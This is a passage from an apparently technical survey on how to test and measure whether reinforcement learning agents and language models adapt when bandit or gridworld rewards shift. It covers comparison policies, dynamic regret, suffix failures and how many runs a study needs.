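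Some experiments change the rewards without testing adaptation. In a simulated-robot benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues discuss, policies were trained on noisy rewards and evaluated on clean ones. Those trained with the smaller amount of noise earned 18% more than a policy trained without noise, and those trained with the larger amount earned 10% more. This compares ways of training a policy, because the finished policies didn't have to respond to any change in rewards.

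### When to change it and whether to tell the agent

A test measures in-context adaptation if the weights stay frozen when the rewards change, and weight adaptation if training continues. An experiment that mixes the two can't show which one restored performance.

In a test of in-context adaptation, the agent usually has to discover the change from its rewards. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) required tasks that the agent couldn't easily infer from its observations. Otherwise, a policy could recognize the task and do well without learning from its rewards. They also required many different tasks, so that a policy couldn't succeed by memorizing one.

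Telling the agent about a change doesn't always help. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied physics rather than rewards, but their design would work for rewards too. They trained policies with and without access to the value of the changed quantity, then tested them inside and outside the training range. When the quantity stayed fixed within each training episode, informed policies did slightly better at balancing a pole (a typical score of 429 against 410). They did much worse with a simulated walker carrying a load (31 against 92), probably because they had overfitted to the three load positions used in training. Experimenters should run both versions to help distinguish a policy that fails to detect a change from one that fails to act on it. However, the informed version may fail for other reasons, for example because a value from outside the training range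 is an unfamiliar input.

### The odd-and-even-arm test

Laskin and colleagues built one of the best-known tests with a shifted task distribution to evaluate their method, Algorithm Distillation (AD). They ran the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm on many ten-armed bandits and saved every pull and reward. Then they trained a transformer to predict UCB's next pull from this history. At test time, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it an empty history for each new bandit, which it filled with its own pulls over 100 trials.

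The more rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. Scores were scaled so that random choice was 0 and UCB was 1, and AD scored close to 1 on the shifted machines. RL², a meta-reinforcement learning method that trains a network directly for total reward, learned well on machines from the training distribution but not on the shifted ones. A third network, with the same design as AD but trained on data from experts that chose well from the start, did poorly on both, presumably because its training data contained no exploration.

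AD probably succeeded in large part because it was trained to imitate UCB. UCB chooses its next arm from the history, regardless of whether the arm's number is odd, so the correct prediction for a given history is the same whatever the training mix. The mix only affects which histories the network is trained on. RL², however, gets more reward in training if it tries odd arms first. The AD result therefore shows that a network can learn an exploration rule and apply it to unusual machines, but it is weak evidence that a policy trained on reward can overcome its prior. The RL² result is more direct evidence on that question, and it was negative.

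*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test for Headless-AD, a version of AD that accepts machines with different numbers of arms. The training data came from running Thompson sampling for 300 steps on each of 10,000 machines with 4 to 20 arms. On 95% of these machines, odd arms had mean payouts between 0.5 and 1, and even arms had mean payouts between 0 and 0.5. On the other 5%, the ranges were swapped. There were two kinds of test machine: one favoured even arms, and the other favoured neither, with every mean drawn from between 0 and 1. Headless-AD came close to Thompson sampling on both kinds, over 100 machines of each and five random seeds.

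About 500 training machines (5%) favoured even arms, so the even-arm test changes how often the policy meets this kind of task but doesn't introduce a new kind. It takes very little evidence to overcome the training mix. Pulling an odd arm gives 0 with an average probability of 0.25 on a machine that favours odd arms and 0.75 on one that favours even arms, so each zero from a new odd arm is 3 to 1 evidence that the machine favours even arms. The training mix sets the starting odds at 19 to 1 for odd arms, and three such zeros change them to 19 to 27. If these are its first three pulls, a Bayesian learner can switch to even arms with 297 steps left.

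The test that favours neither group is, in one sense, less like training. In training, one group of arms was always entirely above 0.5 and the other entirely below. With ten arms and all means drawn independently, only one machine in 512 fits either pattern. But this test also penalises the old preference much less. If an agent finds the best odd arm and never tries an even one, it loses 0.5 per pull on average compared with the best arm on a ten-armed machine that favours even arms. On a machine that favours neither group, the best odd arm has a mean reward of about 0.83 on average and the best of all ten about 0.91, so the agent loses only 0.08. A test that is less like training therefore isn't necessarily a good way to check whether a policy has given up its old preference.

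### A gridworld where training continues

Wibowo and colleagues tried all five kinds of change in their 30 × 30 gridworld. The agent starts on the bottom edge, sees only the cells around it, and moves one cell or stays put at each step. After 250 episodes of training, the rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target changed from (−0.0001, −10, +10) to (−0.1, −1, +1). Training continued for another 150 episodes, so this is a test of weight adaptation.

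The experiment compared three standard algorithms, with five runs each. DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring and reuses stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from fresh experience. The table shows how often the agents reached the target, as a moving average over 50 episodes.

| Algorithm | Before the reward shift | Average afterwards | Lowest point | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
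| DQN | 96% | 75% | 46% | 68% |
| A2C | 81% | 63% | 53% | 61% |
| PPO | 73% | 68% | 50% | 62% |

The shift seems to have hurt PPO's performance least, but PPO was still improving when the shift came, so the drop from 73% to 68% understates the damage. This is why Wibowo and colleagues also ran each algorithm without a shift. Their averages imply that DQN would have reached the target in about 99% of the last 150 episodes without the shift.

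The other shifts affected the algorithms differently. When the obstacles began to move, for example, DQN recovered well and PPO did worse than under any other change. DQN also got the highest overall adaptation score under the reward shift, but several differences between the algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

It isn't clear that a lower success rate was the wrong response to the new rewards. A route of $n$ moves to the target earned $10 - 0.0001n$ before the shift and earns $1 - 0.1n$ after it. The shortest clear route is still the best one, because an agent that hits an obstacle stays where it is and gains nothing.

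But if staying put carries no penalty, a walk of more than ten steps earns less than not moving. At most 221 of the 900 cells lie within ten steps of a given target, and if the target is more than ten rows up, every start on the bottom edge is too far away. The best policy would then have a success rate of 0%, and the falling success rates could be a sign of learning. Wibowo and colleagues list no separate reward for staying put, so it's hard to say how much of the decline was a failure to adapt.

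The same numbers would change the best route if the agent could push through an obstacle and take the penalty. Before the shift, going around would be better unless the detour added more than 100,000 steps, which is impossible on this grid. After the shift, pushing through would be better whenever the detour added more than ten steps, because the penalties for those steps would total more than the obstacle's penalty of 1. But the obstacle's penalty would cancel out the target's reward of 1, so if staying put carries no penalty, neither route would be worth taking. A layout with a twenty-step detour would make a good test if the target's reward after the shift were 5 instead of 1, because the best route would change and the target would still be worth reaching from nearby.

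### Other explanations for a bad score

Shifting the rewards can make the task harder. If training machines pay 0.9 and 0.1 and test machines pay 0.55 and 0.45, even an agent that adapts perfectly needs far more pulls to find the better arm. The odd-and-even swap mostly avoids this because it only relabels the arms. With ten arms, five are good before and after the swap. With five arms, the number of good ones drops from three to two when the rewards shift from odd to even arms, so the test is slightly harder. Where relabelling isn't possible, the experimenter can run a comparison policy that suits the test tasks, as Laskin and colleagues did with UCB.

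The gridworld shift changes both the scale of the rewards and the relative size of the penalty for moving. Dividing all the original rewards by ten gives (−0.00001, −1, +1), which leaves every preference between policies unchanged. Multiplying the penalty for moving by 10,000 then gives the new rewards. The change of scale alone could disrupt training, since DQN's estimates would all be ten times too large. Adding a separate condition in which the rewards are only divided by ten would show how much of the damage comes from scale.

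If the shift leaves the best action unchanged, a policy that ignores rewards can pass the test. The experimenter should therefore work out the best policy before and after the shift, and check how much reward an agent loses by keeping the old one. Even when the best arm has changed, this loss may be so small that random variation hides it, as the calculation for the machines that favour neither group shows.

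Counting the actions an agent tries can also reveal a lack of exploration that its score doesn't show. When Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD with a different loss function, it still got 63% of the way from random choice to Thompson sampling on bandits with 20 to 50 arms. But it tried only 2.4 arms on average, against about 19 for the standard version. It settled on mediocre arms almost at once, and because it skipped exploration, it also avoided the worst ones.

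A policy like AD takes past rewards as input, so it may fail on a reward of −1 just because the number is new to it, even if it could have adapted to a different best arm. To check for this, the experimenter can subtract 1 from every reward in a bandit, so that the arms give −1 or 0. Because the number of pulls is fixed, this doesn't change the best arm or the regret of any choice, so any drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar numbers. The check doesn't work in a gridworld where reaching the target ends the episode, because subtracting a constant at each step penalizes longer walks more, which can change the best policy.

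Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the same reward values and change only which actions produce them, as the odd-and-even test does. If new values are unavoidable, they should at least be in a range that the network can represent. Mráz and Biedenkapp scaled the changed quantity to between −1 and 1, using limits wider than the whole test range. They chose physically plausible limits and didn't fit them to the training or test values, so the inputs neither saturated nor revealed which values the test would use.

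**Settings tuned on the test.** Someone who tries fifty combinations of network size and learning rate and keeps the one that does best after the shift has used the test as part of training. Sinii and colleagues chose their settings by maximizing the final return during evaluation plus the fraction of available actions that the network tried. They describe no separate tasks for tuning, so the search may have favoured settings that happened to suit the test machines. Including the fraction of actions tried also selects directly for exploration, which such a test is meant to measure. A cleaner design uses separate tasks for training, tuning and the final test, with different shifts for tuning and testing. Using test results to choose when to stop training causes the same problem. Mráz and Biedenkapp report results from the end of training in their main comparison, because picking the best stopping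 point would require knowing how well the policy generalizes.

### Why one shift isn't enough

A single test gives one point on a curve. The odd-and-even test could give more points if we varied how many training machines favour even arms and kept the test the same. The last column below extends the earlier calculation to show how many different odd arms must give a reward of 0 before a Bayesian learner rates the even arms as more likely to be better.

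| Training machines that favour even arms | Number out of 10,000 | Zeros needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 500 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

Different kinds of policy should produce different curves. A perfect imitator of UCB would do equally well in every row. A policy that behaves like a Bayesian learner would switch a little later in each successive row and fail completely only in the last. If a network had stopped trying even-numbered arms because they were rarely useful, its performance might drop sharply at 1% or 0.1%. All three could look alike at 5%, the only level Headless-AD tests.

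Sinii and colleagues did run a series of this kind for the number of arms. Headless-AD had trained on machines with up to 20 arms, and they compared it with a version that didn't get a list of the available arms at the start. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling, the results were:

| Arms in the test | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
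| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.55 |

The list seems to help only slightly at 20 arms, but by 50 arms the version without it has lost nearly half its advantage over random choice.

A series should also extend both above and below the training range where possible. Mráz and Biedenkapp tested the pole-balancing policies at 16 pole lengths within, below and above the training range. Very short and very long poles are both difficult, in different ways, whereas with gravity usually only one extreme is hard. A test with shifted rewards could include some payouts that are noisier than in training and some that are less noisy, since a policy may commit too early in one case and explore for too long in the other.

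The steps in a series are comparable only within one kind of change. In the robot benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues analyse, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a policy's observations reduced its return by 84%, while adding the same amount to its actions reduced it by 34%. They caution that equal noise levels may not be equally strong changes. Similarly, if a policy performs well after a tenfold change in reward scale but not after a swap of two arms, the change in scale was not necessarily the larger shift.

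## How is adaptation measured?

A policy's rewards before and after a reward shift aren't comparable, because the shift may also have changed how much reward is available. For example, a policy that earns 70 per episode on its training tasks and 56 after the shift hasn't necessarily kept 80% of its performance.

### Comparison policies

To interpret the 56, an experimenter needs at least two other scores on the same test tasks. One comes from a specialist, a policy with the same network and training budget that trained directly on the test distribution. The other comes from a reward-blind control, which can't see rewards at test time and so can't adapt to them. If the specialist earns 80 and the control earns 50, the policy's normalised recovery is

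$$\frac{\text{policy} - \text{control}}{\text{specialist} - \text{control}} = \frac{56 - 50}{80 - 50} = 0.2$$

The policy therefore gets a fifth of what the specialist gains over the control, which ignores rewards. A score below 0 means the policy does worse than the control, and a score above 1 usually means the specialist needed more training. The score is unreliable when the control and the specialist earn about the same reward. If the control earns 50 and the specialist earns 52, a one-point error in the policy's reward changes its score by 0.5.

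The result also depends on which machines the control was trained on. In the earlier example, the levers pay 0.7 and 0.4, and A is better on 90% of training machines but B is better on 90% of test machines. A control trained on the original mix always pulls A and earns 43 per 100 pulls in the test. One trained on the test mix always pulls B and earns 67. Running both controls lets an experimenter distinguish what the old habit earns from what a policy could earn just by being specialized to the new mix.

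A classical algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling is a useful check on the specialist, since a specialist that earns less reward than UCB is a poor standard. An oracle that always pulls the best arm sets the upper limit, but it is given the payouts in advance. A policy may score below the oracle only because it had to try other arms to find the best one.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) divides an agent's regret by the regret of always pulling the worst arm, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Language models chose among three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, labelled "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In a noiseless clothing-recommendation task, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.00 when the labels were accurate and 1.00 when the experimenters swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. UCB1, which doesn't see labels, scored 0.15. The language model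 did better than UCB1 with accurate labels, but a policy that followed the labels and ignored every reward would have got the same two scores as the language model.

### Measures over time

A single total also doesn't show when the agent earned its reward. An adaptation curve plots the expected reward $J_k$ at each step $k$ after the change, averaged over many runs. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) recommends reporting both the area under this curve, $\sum_k J_k$, and the time the agent takes to recover.

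Recovery time needs a threshold. It's tempting to use 90% of the best available reward, but if the levers pay 10.7 and 10.4, an agent that always pulls the worse one passes immediately. Normalised recovery avoids this problem. If $\rho_k$ is the recovery at step $k$, the recovery time can be defined as

$$N = \min\{k : \rho_j \ge 0.9 \text{ for } j = k, \dots, k+m-1\}$$

where $m$ is the number of steps for which the agent must stay above the threshold, so that one lucky step doesn't count. Some runs never reach it. Leaving them out of the average makes the policy look faster than it is, so the experimenter should report their share separately.

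For policies that adapt over several episodes, Gaya and colleagues measure the average return after the first $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Perf}(K) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau_{K+t})$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the return in episode $i$. The first $K$ episodes don't count, so the agent can explore in them for free. This makes sense for a robot that gets a trial period before it starts work, but not for one whose early mistakes matter. Final performance, the level at which the curve flattens out, ignores the cost of adaptation altogether. A network that needed 100,000 episodes of further training can have the same final performance as one that adapted within a single episode.

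These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose arms A and B have just swapped rewards, so that B now gives an average reward of 0.7 and A gives 0.4. One policy pulls A 5 more times, then pulls B 80% of the time. Another pulls A 40 more times, then always pulls B. Recovery time is measured against a control policy that always pulls A and an upper comparison policy that always pulls B.

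| Measure | Early, incomplete switch | Late, complete switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over 100 pulls | 62.8 | 58 |
| Regret over 100 pulls | 7.2 | 12 |
| Regret over 300 pulls | 19.2 | 12 |
| Pulls before 90% recovery | Never recovers | 40 |
| Final reward per pull | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The early switcher is better over 100 pulls and worse over 300, so the experimenter should fix the horizon before seeing the results.

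None of these measures shows why a policy is slow to adapt. Run and Ding suggest running it once with a history that contains only valid observations and once with outdated observations mixed in. If the policy earns 62 with the clean history and 50 with the mixed one, it can handle the new machine, but the outdated observations lower its reward by 12.

### Dynamic regret

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best single arm. If payouts change during an episode, that comparison can be far too lenient. Suppose arms A and B swap payouts after pull 50 of 100. Always pulling A earns 35 before the swap and 20 after it, a total of 55, and always pulling B also earns 55. An agent that never leaves A therefore has an ordinary regret of 0.

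Dynamic regret fixes this by working out the best arm again at every step:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \mu_t(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t)\right]$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is arm $a$'s mean payout at step $t$. The best sequence of choices earns 70, so the agent that never leaves A has a dynamic regret of 15. One that switches to B 20 pulls after the swap has a dynamic regret of 6, but against the best single arm its regret is −9. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that the gap between the two standards can grow in proportion to the horizon.

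Dynamic regret also reflects changes that don't affect the rewards the agent receives, such as an improvement in an arm it has stopped pulling. Zhang (2026) finds in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that the agent needs fewer pulls to estimate an arm when rewards are less noisy, but it still has to keep checking arms that might have improved.

Even a very good agent will have some dynamic regret. Besbes and colleagues limit how much the payouts can change by a variation budget $V_T$. At each step they take the largest change in any arm's mean, and these changes may add up to at most $V_T$. With $K$ arms, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least order

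$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when payouts are fixed. With $KV_T = 1$ and a million pulls, that is 10,000 against 1,000, leaving out constant factors. A fair standard is therefore an algorithm designed for changing payouts that has the same information as the policy. Zhang proves that even without noise, no single policy can match the rates of algorithms that are told the variation budget for each problem.

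A large variation budget doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has to adapt much. If arm A's mean reward moves back and forth between 0.6 and 0.8 while arm B's stays at 0.4, the total variation keeps growing but A is always the better arm. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) makes the related point that regret bounds may count every change in the payouts, even if the best arm changes far less often. An experimenter should report both the variation budget and the number of times the best arm changes.

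In tasks with states, such as a gridworld, the comparison is with a sequence of optimal policies, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it. Calculating the optimal policy after every change is feasible on a small grid but rarely for a simulated robot, where a specialist has to stand in for it. (LoCA regret, a measure for changes confined to one part of an environment, comes up later.)

### What the agent chooses

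Rewards are noisy, so it can be more informative to look at the agent's choices. The simplest measure is best-arm frequency, the share of pulls that go to the best arm. Greedy-choice frequency is the share that go to the arm with the highest average so far. A suffix failure is an episode in which the agent never chooses the best arm from some step $t$ until the end. Over $N$ episodes, the suffix failure frequency is

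$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_s^{(i)} \ne a^{*} \text{ for all } s = t, \dots, T\right]$$

where $a_s^{(i)}$ is the choice at step $s$ of episode $i$ and $a^{*}$ is the best arm. If the best arm changes during the episode, $a^{*}$ should be the new one and $t$ should come after the change.

Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues used suffix failures in *Can large language models explore in-context?* because their runs were too short to judge by reward. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of a bandit and the history of pulls so far, then asked which arm to pull next. The main bandit had five arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompts varied in five ways, including whether they hinted at the need to explore, whether they listed every past pull or summarised the results for each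 arm, and whether they let the model reason before answering. Each pull required a query, so GPT-4 got only 10 runs of 100 pulls for each of 10 main configurations. The classical algorithms got 1,000 runs each.

The table shows some of the results, with rewards rescaled so that always pulling the best arm would give 1 on average and never pulling it would give 0. Suffix failures are counted from the halfway point. The evenness score is the share of pulls that went to the least-used arm, multiplied by the number of arms, so an agent that pulls all arms equally often scores 1.

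| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

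GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although in half its runs it never pulled the best arm after the midpoint (a suffix failure). One reason is that randomness in the payouts alone moves a single run's rescaled reward by about 0.25 in either direction. The other is that each run lasted only 100 pulls, and UCB spends much of that time exploring. It therefore scores about 0.5 on average, the same as an agent that settles on the best arm immediately in half its runs and never finds it in the other half. With more pulls, UCB's score rises towards 1 while the other agent's stays at 0.5. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt for 500 pulls, more than 60% of 20 runs had suffix failures and the reward fell well below that of the classical algorithms.

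An agent can also avoid suffix failures by never settling on one option, as GPT-4 did when it answered with probabilities. The evenness score detects this. Only the configuration in the last row avoided both problems. In 40 further runs of 200 pulls each, its suffix failure rate was 3%, against 12% for a version that saw the raw history instead of a summary. The version with more failures again had the higher median reward (0.65 against 0.54).

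Greedy-choice frequency is hard to interpret by itself. The basic prompt led to fewer greedy choices than Thompson sampling but far more suffix failures. Greedy-choice frequency can also be misleading after a reward shift. Suppose B's observed average is 0.4 when the levers swap reward rates. If the agent keeps choosing A, A's observed average falls from 0.7 towards 0.4 but, apart from chance, never drops below it. The agent would therefore have a greedy-choice frequency of 100%, even though B is now the better lever.

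The regret from a suffix failure depends on the gap between the arms. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) therefore counts a learning failure only if the best arm is better by at least some margin $c$ and gets at most $N$ pulls. Regret is then at least $c(T - N)$, which grows linearly with the horizon $T$. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the agent pulls the best arm 5 times out of 500, regret is at least 99.

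The models in that 2024 study are long out of date, but *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that state-of-the-art language models still explore too little on three interactive tasks, often doing significantly worse than simple heuristics. On the three-armed machines of Austin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B roughly matched UCB1 when the labels were random strings, but those payouts had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best one. Researchers also still use suffix failure as a measure, for example in *DORA Explorer* (2026), which presents a method for making language models explore more.

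### Why averages hide failures

The experimenter needs to show the whole distribution of regret, or at least the share of episodes that went badly, because a mean or median can hide failures. Suppose one policy has a regret of 5 in 90% of episodes and 150 in the other 10%, while another always has a regret of 20. Their mean regrets are nearly equal, at 4.5 + 15 = 19.5 and 20. Their medians are 5 and 20, which makes the first policy look much better. Averaged adaptation curves have the same problem. If half the runs adapt immediately and half never do, the average curve looks like that of a policy that adapts halfway.

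Training can improve average performance while making failures more common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained a Qwen 2.5 language model with 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with bell-curve payouts, rewarding it for making the same choices as UCB. In 300-pull episodes, training raised the share of pulls on the best arm from 63% to 86%, above UCB's 81%. But in 9.4% of test episodes the trained model never pulled the best arm in the second half, compared with 4.7% for UCB and none for the untrained model. In its written reasoning, the trained model used a formula much like UCB's, but its bonus for an arm depended only on that arm's own pulls. UCB's bonus also grows while the agent pulls other arms, so every arm eventually gets another try. Without that growth, the model could stop trying an arm and never return to it.

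Some hand-designed algorithms have this weakness too. Fan and Glynn prove that for many payout families, if an algorithm's expected regret grows as slowly as possible, its regret exceeds $x$ with probability roughly $1/x$, over a wide range of $x$. If the probability were exactly $1/x$, regrets between 100 and 1,000 would be ten times rarer than regrets between 10 and 100 but would contribute as much to the mean. A small test could easily miss these large regrets and underestimate even the mean. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that the condition behind the $1/x$ result fails for some broader classes of payouts, including all payouts within a known range, so large regrets may be less common there.

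### How many runs are enough

Chen and colleagues tested each policy on 64 episodes, and the untrained model had no suffix failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in 64 independent episodes is $(1-p)^{64}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.046$. The untrained model's true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. With 10 episodes, as in the main GPT-4 experiments, the upper limit is 26% if none fail. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure.

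Small counts also make comparisons uncertain. The trained model's 9.4% is six episodes and UCB's 4.7% is three, a difference that could easily be chance. Six failures against none is stronger evidence. Both models faced the same 64 machines, and if each failure were equally likely to fall on either model, all six would fall on the same one about 3% of the time.

Testing every policy on the same machines, called pairing, can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose each policy's reward varies from machine to machine with a standard deviation of 20, mostly because some machines pay more than others. If the two policies' rewards have a correlation of 0.9, measuring the difference between their averages to within a standard error of 1 takes 80 paired episodes, compared with 800 episodes for each policy on separate machines. For bandits, the experimenter can also draw each arm's payouts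 in advance, so that the tenth pull of an arm pays the same whichever policy makes it.

More test episodes can't make up for having trained only one network, because networks trained with identical settings can behave differently, as Lange and Sprekeler's did. If $n$ training runs get $m$ test episodes each, the standard error of the average reward is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

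where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between trained networks and $\sigma_w$ is that between episodes of the same network. With $\sigma_b = 10$ and $\sigma_w = 20$, testing one network on 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 10.0. Testing ten networks on 100 episodes each gives 3.2.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how to choose the number of training runs based on the size of the difference an experiment needs to detect. Later recommendations vary widely. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that 5 runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 may not be enough if a few runs differ greatly from the rest. *Position* (2024) found that the usual bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the observed runs, were unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm and environment. In *CRAX* (2026),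 a benchmark with eight environments, runs beyond the fifth narrowed the intervals only a little on most tasks. But intervals from only a few runs can be misleadingly narrow. On two of those tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with 3 because the first three happened to agree.

A confidence interval for the mean is also a poor measure of how much individual networks differ. The interval may be narrow even if 10 of 100 networks never adapt, so the share of failing networks needs its own interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports an interval for the probability that a new training run succeeds. When none of 50 runs succeeded, the upper limit was 7.1%. That interval is two-sided and comes from a different formula, so it is somewhat wider than the calculation for the 64 episodes would give.

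## Do agents trained on one set of bandit payouts cope with another?

Trained agents often do well on bandits with unfamiliar payouts, mostly when the rule that worked best in training also works best in the test. An early experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, includes some shifts that change the best rule and some that don't. They trained small recurrent networks on five kinds of two-armed bandit and tested them on all five. Every pull paid 0 or 1, and the bandits differed only in how likely each arm was to pay 1.

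| Kind of machine | Probability that each arm pays |
|---|---|
| Independent | Two separate random numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Linked, uniform | A random number between 0 and 1 for one arm, and 1 minus that number for the other |
| Linked, easy | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Linked, medium | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Linked, hard | 0.6 and 0.4 |

At each step, a network received its last action, the resulting reward and the step number as input. The researchers trained the networks for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights. Networks trained and tested on independent machines had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the Bayesian ideal. Networks that didn't receive rewards as input performed at chance even on the easy machines, so the normal networks must have been using their rewards to choose.

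Networks trained on machines with linked arms did better on linked machines than networks trained on independent ones, because they had learned that each arm's payouts are evidence about the other's. That knowledge hurt their performance on independent machines. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, a learner that assumes the two probabilities sum to 1 and starts with the 0.6 arm will win 60% of the time, infer that the other arm would win only 40% of the time, and keep pulling the worse arm, losing an average of 0.3 per pull compared with the better one. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the learner treats every zero from one arm as evidence in favour of the other, so it keeps switching.

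Transfer among the linked machines was mostly good. Networks trained on easy or medium machines did well on the uniform kind, and they did as well on hard machines as networks trained on those, or slightly better. But networks trained on hard machines did relatively poorly on the other linked kinds.

The good transfer is less impressive than it looks, because all four linked kinds have the same optimal rule. A win on arm A and a loss on arm B are equally strong evidence that A is better, so the agent can count each as a point for A, count the opposite results as points for B, and pull the arm with more points. A point multiplies the odds that an arm is the better one by 9 on an easy machine and by only 1.5 on a hard one, which affects how confident the agent should be but not which arm it should choose. Exploring has no extra value, since pulling either arm is equally informative. Moving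 from easy to hard machines therefore tests robustness, while moving from linked to independent machines tests whether a network can stop using a rule that no longer works. None of the frozen networks trained on linked machines fully did so.

This may also explain why training on hard machines transferred badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training may produce a policy more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem is so hard. A network that had mastered hard machines would have the right rule for the others too, so the difficulty probably explains the poor transfer. Choosing the wrong arm lowers the expected reward by 0.2 per pull on a hard machine and 0.8 on an easy one, so training on hard machines gives the network a much weaker signal. Hard machines also rarely produce long winning streaks. The better arm gives a reward 20 times in a row about 12%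 of the time on an easy machine and 0.004% of the time on a hard one, so a network trained on hard machines has to extrapolate when it sees such a streak.

However, the result for each combination of training and test machines is an average over the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, which were chosen by their performance on other episodes of the same test. The networks were therefore selected partly for how well they transferred.

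### Unfamiliar noise and payout families

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different kind of shift on DPT, the transformer that predicts a bandit's best arm. They trained it on five-armed bandits with bell-curve payouts, whose means lay between 0 and 1 and whose standard deviation was 0.3. At test time the frozen network started with an empty history. At each step it chose an arm at random, weighting each arm by its predicted probability of being the best.

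On machines like those it was trained on, DPT had about as little regret as UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. It stayed robust when the researchers changed the noise level, and it still performed well when they replaced the bell-curve payouts with payouts of 0 or 1. The tests used 200 machines, and DPT received no further training.

Switching to 0-or-1 payouts is a fairly mild change, because zero and one are ordinary rewards for a network trained on values scattered around that range, and their standard deviation is never above 0.5. The network may need somewhat more evidence before it settles on an arm, but favouring arms with high averages still works. The UCB baseline was also unusual. It added $\sqrt{1/n}$ to the average of an arm with $n$ pulls, which Lee and colleagues chose because it performed best among a few plausible values. Unlike the bonus in UCB1, this one doesn't depend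 on the length of the run, so UCB1's regret guarantee doesn't apply.

Lee and colleagues also bound regret when the task distribution shifts. If no task is more than $C$ times as common in the test as in training, average regret in the test is at most $C$ times average regret in training. This follows because regret on a task can't be negative. Suppose lever A is better on 90% of training machines and lever B is better on 90% of test machines. Machines where B is better are then nine times as common in the test, so a policy with an average regret of 3 in training has an average regret of at most 27 in the test. The bound doesn't cover the switch from bell-curve to 0-or-1 payouts, because the new machines never occur in training, so $C$ is infinite.

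How the arms in a log were chosen can matter as well as the payouts. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on logs in which the best arm appeared more often than it would by chance, as if an expert had made some of the choices. When picking an arm from a fixed log, this version behaved like an algorithm that penalizes rarely tried arms. The original DPT, given the same kind of log, behaved like Thompson sampling. Penalizing rarely tried arms makes sense if an expert helped produce the log, but it could be a mistake if the choices were random.

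Later in-context learners, such as Headless-AD and the 2026 DPT variants, changed other parts of the design. Other researchers started from language models that had already learned arithmetic, and perhaps something about bandits, from text.

### Four ways to train a language model on bandits

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen 2.5 language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one of two families of five-armed bandits. In the Gaussian family, each arm's payouts followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the arms' means were drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. In the Bernoulli family, payouts were 0 or 1, and each arm's probability of paying 1 could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before each choice, the model saw each arm's pull count and average reward, then reasoned in writing. Training episodes lasted 50 pulls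 and test episodes lasted 300.

The researchers compared four training signals:

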